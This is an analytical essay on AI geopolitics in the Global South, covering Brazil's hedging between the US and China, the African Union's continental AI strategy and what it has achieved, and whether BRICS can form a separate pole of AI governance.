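Even with the tariffs in force, Lula sent Congress a separate bill on competition in digital markets in September 2025. It would give Cade, the competition authority, more power over the largest platforms. By July 2026, Republicans were urging Trump to retaliate against Brazil's plans to regulate large technology companies, Opera Mundi reported. In mid-November, deputies were still negotiating the text, and Motta expected the vote to slip by another week (Vilanova, 2026, *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*).

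### Whether Brazil is hedging

Brazil signed a political agreement with China, while its AI ties with the United States are mostly commercial. In 2021 it also let telephone companies use Huawei equipment in their commercial 5G networks despite American pressure, whereas India did not allow this.

It is harder to establish whether Brazil loses anything by making these commitments. The tariffs hurt, but Trump imposed them over Bolsonaro and the treatment of American platforms, so they are weak evidence that Brazil gives anything up to keep its ties with Beijing. They do show that Lula's government would accept losses rather than let Washington dictate its digital rules, and a government unwilling to do so could not hedge between the US and China for long.

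Brazil could leave WAICO with almost no consequences, since it has not ratified the agreement. A break with American suppliers would be far more damaging. Brazil has the largest known reserves of rare earths after China, and American manufacturers want them, but a new mine takes years to open, while the US Commerce Department can refuse an export licence in a day. Brazil is therefore hedging in diplomacy and, to some extent, in the investment it attracts, but it depends on the United States for chips.

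### The African Union's strategy

Ministers from African Union member states adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, led the drafting with technical support from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and contributions from African development bodies and member states' experts. The strategy has five focus areas and fifteen action points, grouped here by subject.

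| Focus area | Action points, with their numbers in the strategy |
|---|---|
| Harnessing AI's benefits | Adoption in the public sector (2), in priority sectors such as farming, health and education (3) and in private companies (4); support for start-ups (5) |
| Addressing risks | Governance and regulation (1); ethical principles (10); technical standards for safety and security (11) |
| Building capabilities | Data and computing (6); information integrity and media literacy (7); skills (8); research (9) |
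| Cooperation | Coordination within Africa (13); a larger part in global AI governance (14); partnerships with the rest of the world (15) |
| Investment | Public and private money for AI (12) |

The first phase of the African Union's strategy, in 2025 and 2026, is for writing national strategies, raising money and setting up institutions, including an advisory board. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects begin only in 2028, two years before the strategy ends. The strategy has no budget and does not bind member states, which keep the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into national policy.

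The African Union's AI strategy warns that AI developed elsewhere could undermine national sovereignty, and that a handful of companies already hold most of the data on Africa's population. It calls for African governments and companies to provide most of the investment, so that the continent has sovereign capabilities. Yet it also calls for foreign money and technical help, including from companies that profit from African users' data. These aims are compatible only if African investment grows quickly, and the strategy describes the private sector's contribution as insignificant.

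The strategy does not advise members on the rivalry between the United States and China, or on how to choose between companies such as Huawei and Microsoft. It lists European, Canadian and British rules as practices to consider, and it proposes that African states agree on common positions before major international meetings.

### What had happened by late 2026

African countries have made their clearest progress on national AI strategies. Six had one when the AU adopted its own. By April 2026, 16 did, according to a report by the payments company Yellow Card that AlgeriaTech cited. South Africa was still at the framework stage in December (Williams, 2026, *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*), and Gabon was close to finishing its strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*). But AlgeriaTech reported that half of the AU's members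 had neither adopted a strategy nor published a draft.

The published plans vary in substance. Kenya's plan has measurable targets, including more than 100,000 kilometres of optical fibre by 2027. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* summarised a review of 20 countries, few of which had backed their plans with laws or budgets. The shortage of specialists in government may be the harder problem. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* reported that the Global Index on Responsible AI identified weak institutions as the main obstacle to responsible AI in Africa.

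Africa now has a continent-wide AI council, though the AU does not run it alone. In April 2025, 49 African countries endorsed the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) at a summit in Kigali (Carnegie Endowment). The declaration placed an Africa AI Council under Smart Africa, an alliance of governments and companies. The AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, jointly chair Smart Africa's steering committee. Smart Africa's board announced the council's 15 members in November 2025, after more than 400 people had applied (allAfrica, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council*). The council had met in person by March 2026 (Wolfenden, 2026, *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting*).

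Funding has been slower to arrive. The Kigali summit also announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, but The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means* described this as an ambition to raise the money. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (January 2026) still expressed doubts about the fund, noting that about 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have since launched a separate $10 billion initiative, according to iAfrica, but it is also a plan to raise investment.

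Africa has about a fifth of the world's people and 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, according to an industry report covered by ITWeb. The analyst Guy Zibi gave a higher figure for the continent's live capacity, 500 to 600 megawatts, but also put its share of world compute below 1 per cent (Okonji, 2026, *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute*). He estimated its share of AI computing at about 0.2 per cent (The Guardian Nigeria, 2026, *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap*).

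Growth alone will not close the gap. TechAfrica News (2026) cited a forecast that African capacity would triple by 2030 while world capacity quadrupled. On those figures, Africa's share of world capacity would fall by a quarter, although the report called it broadly flat. Outside South Africa, only about a third of the capacity already built was in use or ready for use.

### Separate agreements

While the AU drafted common positions, its members made their own deals. Huawei built Senegal's national data centre with Chinese finance, and it opened in 2021. Rwanda signed an agreement with the American company Anthropic in February 2026 on AI in health and education. Germany's development agency has supported AI projects in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda. The UAE announced a $1 billion programme for AI in Africa in November 2025. The African company Cassava has received about 3,000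 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa, according to CIO Africa's *Inside Africa's push to bring the AI era home*.

Kenya has gone furthest in combining partners. It signed the WAICO agreement, Huawei built the government's data centre at Konza, and in 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion data-centre project at Olkaria, near Naivasha. Kenya therefore has a stronger claim to be hedging than the AU.

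The Africa AI Council reflects the same differences. Its seven ministers come from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe, according to The Herald's *Smart Africa’s board unveils inaugural AI council*. Of these countries, only Algeria, Kenya and Togo had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July.

### Whether an organisation can hedge

Kuik and the other scholars of hedging wrote about states, but the idea could also apply to an organisation. The European Union negotiates trade agreements for its members and passes laws that bind them, so it could keep ties with two rival powers and accept the disadvantages. The AU has no comparable authority over AI. Even its treaties bind only the members that ratify them, and its convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in 2014, entered into force only in 2023.

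The three-question test gives odd results for the AU because the AU does not buy chips or license models itself. It has partnerships with many powers, but it would bear little of the harm if a supplier withdrew, and it has no supply contract to leave.

Africa as a whole would be hedged only if AU members could share computing capacity or switch to one another's suppliers. Some members work with China and others with the United States, but if Senegal lost its Chinese supplier, Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic would not help it. The AU strategy proposes sharing computing capacity but does not provide the means to do so.

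### Competition or fragmentation

The optimistic view is that the separate deals make suppliers compete. A government that can turn to Huawei, Microsoft or an Emirati investor can ask for better prices, local training or a domestic data centre. It also need not wait for the 54 other African Union members to agree. Kenya has attracted all three suppliers, which a slow continental negotiation might not have achieved.

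Critics of the separate deals can argue that most African markets are too small to offer a cloud company much, and that small countries have few officials who can judge a contract. Suppliers can also make governments compete for investment with tax breaks or access to public data. AlgeriaTech warned of a "two-speed Africa" in which countries with weak administrations fall behind.

Both views can be right, because the first is about competition among sellers and the second about competition among buyers. By buying together, African governments could compete less with each other and still benefit from competition among sellers. They did this in 2021, when a trust set up by the AU ordered 220 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine for its members, although deliveries came well after those to rich countries. Compute would be harder to share than vaccines, because a data centre has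 to be in one country and every government would like to host it.

A smaller group may find this easier. The eight-member East African Community has a draft AI strategy before its ministers (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*). Its members have also committed to a regional AI fund, iAfrica reported. Only two members, Kenya and Tanzania, had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July, so the eight would still have to agree on whose technology the fund should buy.

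## BRICS and the case for a separate Global South pole

BRICS is the most prominent forum in which India, Brazil and several African states discuss AI without the United States. By Jiang's figures, its eleven members have nearly half the world's population and a little over a quarter of its economic output. Some scholars and officials hope BRICS can become a third centre of AI governance, so that developing countries can do more than choose between American and Chinese offers.

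### What a pole needs

A pole is a centre with enough capability and cohesion to set terms that others must take into account. In AI, a pole would have to meet three conditions:

1. It has capability of its own: chips, models, money and skilled people that outsiders cannot withdraw.
2. Others follow its rules, usually because they want access to its market or technology.
3. Its members act together under pressure, even when an outside power offers one of them a better deal for breaking ranks.

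A pole need not be equally strong on all three. European AI companies trail their American and Chinese rivals, but foreign companies still adjust their products to European Union law to reach the bloc's 450 million customers. A large market can partly make up for weak technology if the governments that control it agree on the rules.

China's membership complicates the case for BRICS as a separate pole. China produces about three-fifths of the group's economic output and has most of its AI capability. Jiang cites a Stanford University estimate that China accounted for 61 per cent of the world's AI patents in 2022, while the other members' shares were low. If BRICS meets the first condition only because of China, it may be a Chinese bloc rather than a separate pole. One can tell the difference by asking what the other members would have left if China withdrew its technology, and whether they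 could make China accept terms it disliked.

### The Rio statement

The group's main text on AI is the BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, adopted in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. It was the first leader-level consensus document BRICS had released on the subject, according to *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025), an article from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

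The leaders put the UN at the centre of AI governance and want governments to avoid fragmented and duplicate efforts "at all costs". China proposed WAICO later the same month, which is hard to reconcile with the call to avoid duplication.

BRICS leaders support every country's right to write its own AI rules, protect its data and develop "technological autonomy", but they also want to avoid regulatory fragmentation. These aims conflict when countries choose different rules, and the leaders do not explain which should take priority.

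They encourage open-source development and small, specialised open models, which cost less to run, but only "in line with national policies and priorities". That qualification lets a government keep its best models closed. They also call for fewer barriers to finance and better access to "critical components", which would include advanced chips, but they do not mention American export controls.

The passages on data are more specific. The leaders want developing countries to have secure access to good data, and they want copyright protection against unauthorised use by AI companies, with mechanisms for fair payment. Digital Watch's *BRICS calls for AI data regulations amid challenges with de-dollarisation* linked this demand to growing frustration with technology companies that train models on unlicensed material.

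The guidelines cover only non-military AI, which probably made agreement easier among eleven governments that include Russia, Iran and two nuclear-armed rivals, China and India. The leaders created no fund or organisation and set no deadlines. In a paragraph on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work, their concern is that a few companies or countries might control it. They propose no tests or limits for the most capable models.

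How much of the text reflects China's agenda is disputed. *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025), by the consultancy Trivium China, states its view in its title. Like the BRICS text, China's 2023 proposals stressed the UN, equal treatment of states and a larger voice for developing countries. But India and Brazil have wanted these things for decades, and the text's demands for fair competition and payment to copyright owners resemble bills before Brazil's Congress. In PM India's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*, Narendra Modi, who had no reason to promote a Chinese programme, called the document a "positive step".

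### What changed in New Delhi

India chaired BRICS in 2026. In May, the BRICS foreign ministers agreed on a paragraph about AI, which appears in the *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). The leaders' New Delhi Declaration of 12 September follows that paragraph closely, judging by the detailed account in webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026).

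The ministers' paragraph covers access to AI resources, trustworthy technology, science, energy efficiency, and economic growth and social good. It does not mention the UN, sovereignty, open-source models or artificial general intelligence. The topics it covers are close to the pillars of February's AI Impact declaration, so India brought into BRICS a way of talking about AI that Washington had already accepted. But the leaders committed to implementing the Rio statement, so they have not abandoned its demands.

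The leaders also added practical subjects, which webindia123 listed as AI in electricity grids, cybersecurity in finance, cooperation between patent and copyright offices, and preparation for health emergencies. They welcomed a discussion paper on AI and the green economy and repeated the Rio demand for fair payment to rights holders. They congratulated India on its summit and acknowledged China's annual AI conference in Shanghai. webindia123's account does not mention WAICO, although most BRICS members had signed its agreement. India had not signed, and it could have blocked an endorsement under the consensus rule.

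None of the AI projects in that account comes with a budget. Some are existing working groups, and one is an initiative to set up a centre for smart grids and energy storage. Modi told the summit that members now had to turn their resolutions into "concrete results", according to IANS's *New Delhi Declaration gives clear direction to shared resolve* (2026).

### Russia's three projects and China's centre

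Russia has promoted AI cooperation through BRICS more persistently than most other members. Three of its projects have different sponsors and purposes, though commentators often treat them as one.

| Project | Who would take part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance Network, launched in December 2024 | National AI associations and development institutions from BRICS countries and elsewhere | Joint research and access to one another's markets |
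| BRICS AI alliance, proposed by the Russian Direct Investment Fund in 2024 | Companies and investors | Investment in shared AI projects |
| AI ethics code | Governments and companies | Common ethical principles |

President Vladimir Putin announced the AI Alliance Network in Moscow at the annual AI conference of Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads much of Russia's AI development. The network's members are associations, so joining does not commit their governments to anything. The investment fund's proposal was more commercial. Neither the network nor the proposal seems to have produced a shared model or data centre so far.

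This is partly because the United States has sanctioned both Sberbank and the fund, and it can also punish foreign banks that deal with them. An Indian or Emirati company that needs American chips would take a large risk by joining a project with either.

The ethics code began in Russia, where Russian technology companies signed a voluntary version in 2021. Jiang reports that Russia proposed AI ethics guidelines to BRICS in 2024, when it hosted the summit in Kazan, and invited the other members to work on a common framework. At the 2025 summit in Rio, the leaders cited UNESCO's ethics recommendation instead. The ministers' AI paragraph of May 2026 mentions none of the three Russian projects.

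Russia's greatest need is chips. Since 2022 it has struggled to buy advanced processors from Nvidia and AMD. Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest equipment to replace. Jiang describes billions of roubles of state investment in domestic alternatives, including a processor called Elbrus-8C. Elbrus-8C shows how far Russia has to go, because it is a general-purpose processor rather than a specialised AI chip, and its Russian designers relied on a Taiwanese factory that stopped supplying them after the invasion of Ukraine. Jiang also writes that Russia sees BRICS as a way around Western restrictions. Apart from China, the other members have little to offer it, and China is short of advanced chips itself.

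China has its own project, the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center. President Xi Jinping told the Kazan summit that China had recently set it up. It has an operational base in Shanghai, where students from a BRICS summer school saw demonstrations and met Chinese experts in July 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. This is modest work, but officials and engineers from other members can visit, and China can follow a demonstration with an offer of models or equipment. Russia cannot match that, and it is China's customer as well as its competitor. In January 2025 the Kremlin published an order from Putin telling the government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI.

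### Divisions inside BRICS

The most detailed account of disagreements within BRICS is a Chinese report that Jiang led at Fudan University in Shanghai. The university released it at the city's AI conference in July 2026. The report groups BRICS members by how much they depend on Western technology.

| Position | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Highly dependent, but trying to limit the risk | India, Saudi Arabia, UAE | India invites American cloud companies but requires some sensitive data to stay in the country. The Gulf states accept American security conditions. |
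| Seeking other partners to reduce dependence | Brazil, South Africa, Egypt | South Africa favours joint computing networks with companies from developing countries. Egypt invests in AI parks with Chinese companies. |
| Cut off by sanctions and forced towards self-sufficiency | Russia, Iran | Russia funds its own chips. Iranian companies develop models with Russian researchers. |

Jiang concludes that these differences make it harder to buy equipment jointly and share computing power. This part of the report is more persuasive than its complaints about Western "suppression", because a Chinese institution has little to gain from exaggerating the differences.

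The grouping is weaker on two points. Brazil's place in the middle reflects its ambitions more than its purchases, since it still depends on American chips. China, Indonesia and Ethiopia are in none of the groups, and China's omission matters most. Jiang measures only dependence on the West, so Egypt's Chinese partnerships count as an escape from dependence, though an Egyptian official might reasonably worry that they create a new dependence. The report also gives China a central role, recommending that BRICS use Chinese training seminars as a model and draw on Chinese expertise to write common auditing guidelines.

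*Relatório do Evento* (2025), the Brazilian think tank CEBRI's record of a discussion after the Rio summit, describes the 2024 enlargement of BRICS as a source of operational problems and political contradictions as well as opportunities.

### The argument for a pole

Supporters of a separate pole start from the interests BRICS members share. Belli (2025), writing from Brazil in *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries*, writes that the members, despite their political differences, all have reasons to depend less on foreign technology and keep the freedom to regulate it. In *Political and Legal Aspects of BRICS Cooperation*, the Moscow-based scholars Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov (2026) object to treating AI governance as a contest between a "Brussels" approach and a "California" one, and discuss BRICS as the source of an alternative. *BRICS nations build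 sovereign AI ecosystem*, in Tanzania's Daily News, presents independence from Western cloud companies and models as a central BRICS goal.

According to this argument, if the members share this interest, they can combine Chinese technology with Indian and Brazilian markets, Gulf money and many UN votes. Outsiders would then have to take their terms into account.

The Indian scholar C. Raja Mohan questioned the idea of a Global South in *Is There Such a Thing as a Global South?* (2023), arguing that the label obscures how much these countries differ. Countries that want less dependence can also choose opposite policies. India pursues that goal partly by working with American companies, and Egypt partly by working with Chinese ones.

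**Capability.** Without China, BRICS fails this condition. India's public computing pool and the UAE's newest data centres run on American chips, which Russia can barely obtain. Ethiopia has a more basic problem. Jiang notes that only about 55 per cent of its people had electricity in 2022. The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026), which brings together the members' national academies, acknowledged that AI capability remains concentrated in a few countries and firms.

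China's membership gives BRICS some of the world's best open models. The other members can keep the versions they have downloaded, but they rely on Chinese laboratories for new ones. Using these models would diversify their supply, making them less dependent on the United States and more dependent on China, but it would not give them an AI capability of their own.

Plans for shared infrastructure have moved slowly. World Politics Review's *BRICS Wants to Shape Global AI Governance, Too* noted in 2024 that an undersea cable bypassing the United States and Europe had never been built, although cooperation on satellite data had progressed. In May 2026 the foreign ministers were still welcoming progress on discussions of a feasibility study for a cable between BRICS countries.

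BRICS has AI principles but no rules that a company must obey. Jiang notes that it has no data-protection arrangement comparable to the EU's, and that China, Russia, India and Brazil differ on where companies must store data and who supervises them. A developer that ignored the Rio statement would face no penalty in a member state unless that state had its own law. Ten more countries, including Nigeria, Malaysia and Kazakhstan, have become BRICS partners, but the group has no common AI law for them to adopt.

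Payment for training data is the most promising exception. Brazil's AI bill would require developers to pay copyright owners, and in December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence with royalties. If both countries passed compatible laws, developers would face the same demand in markets with more than 1.6 billion people, which few could ignore. The two countries could do this without Chinese technology, and it would be the group's first real step towards the second condition.

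The clearest test of BRICS unity came in 2025. During the Rio summit, President Trump threatened an extra 10 per cent tariff on countries that supported what he called the anti-American policies of BRICS. By the end of August, Brazil and India both faced tariffs of 50 per cent on many goods. Lula convened the BRICS leaders by video in September, and Modi sent his foreign minister in his place. The participants criticised trade coercion but did not agree on joint retaliation, and India and Brazil negotiated separately with the United States.

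The group has also struggled with disputes among its own members. In May 2026 the foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement because of the Iran war, so India issued a chair's statement, with a footnote recording one member's reservations about the paragraphs on Gaza's future and Red Sea shipping. But in September the leaders adopted their declaration by consensus after negotiating over the differences between Iran and the UAE, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026). That took diplomatic skill and shows the group can survive a war that divides its members. Still, agreeing on a text is much easier than refusing an attractive offer. When Washington made the UAE's leading AI company choose between American chips and Chinese equipment, BRICS gave it no reason to refuse the chips.

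### Votes without frontier models

Defenders of the idea can reply that these conditions are the wrong test, because developing countries could have influence without building frontier models. They have most of the votes at the UN, so they can decide which subjects it discusses, who sits on its panels and which projects it considers legitimate. In Rio, BRICS leaders promised to seek a common position on the UN's scientific panel and its annual dialogue on AI.

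The appointment of that panel is the closest case in AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not stop the appointment, but many of its allies, including European ones, voted in favour, so the panel would probably have gone ahead without a common BRICS position.

The UN treaty on cybercrime is a better example of what a majority can do. In 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations that Russia had proposed and the United States and the European Union opposed. Most of the votes in favour came from developing countries. The opponents joined the talks to limit what they saw as the damage, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024. The majority therefore changed the outcome, although it was backing a Russian proposal and Western states influenced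 the final text.

Developing countries won a more useful victory at the World Trade Organization in 2001, when Brazil, India and a group of African states obtained a declaration that patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health. The declaration strengthened governments' right to override drug patents during the HIV epidemic. Developing countries didn't own the patents, but Indian companies could make the drugs cheaply, so poor countries had somewhere to buy them.

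The drugs case supports the defenders' view that a coalition can change rules it did not write. It also suggests that the change matters much more when at least one member can supply the goods. In AI, the supplier would most likely be China. A UN majority could give political support to open models and discourage governments from restricting them, but it could not make the US Commerce Department approve chip exports.

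China will chair BRICS in 2027 and host the next summit. It has an obvious reason to seek the group's endorsement of WAICO, but it will need India's consent. If India gets something in return, such as guaranteed access to future Chinese models or a say in how WAICO writes its standards, the other members will have shown that they can bargain with China inside BRICS. An endorsement without such concessions would make the group look more like China's bloc.
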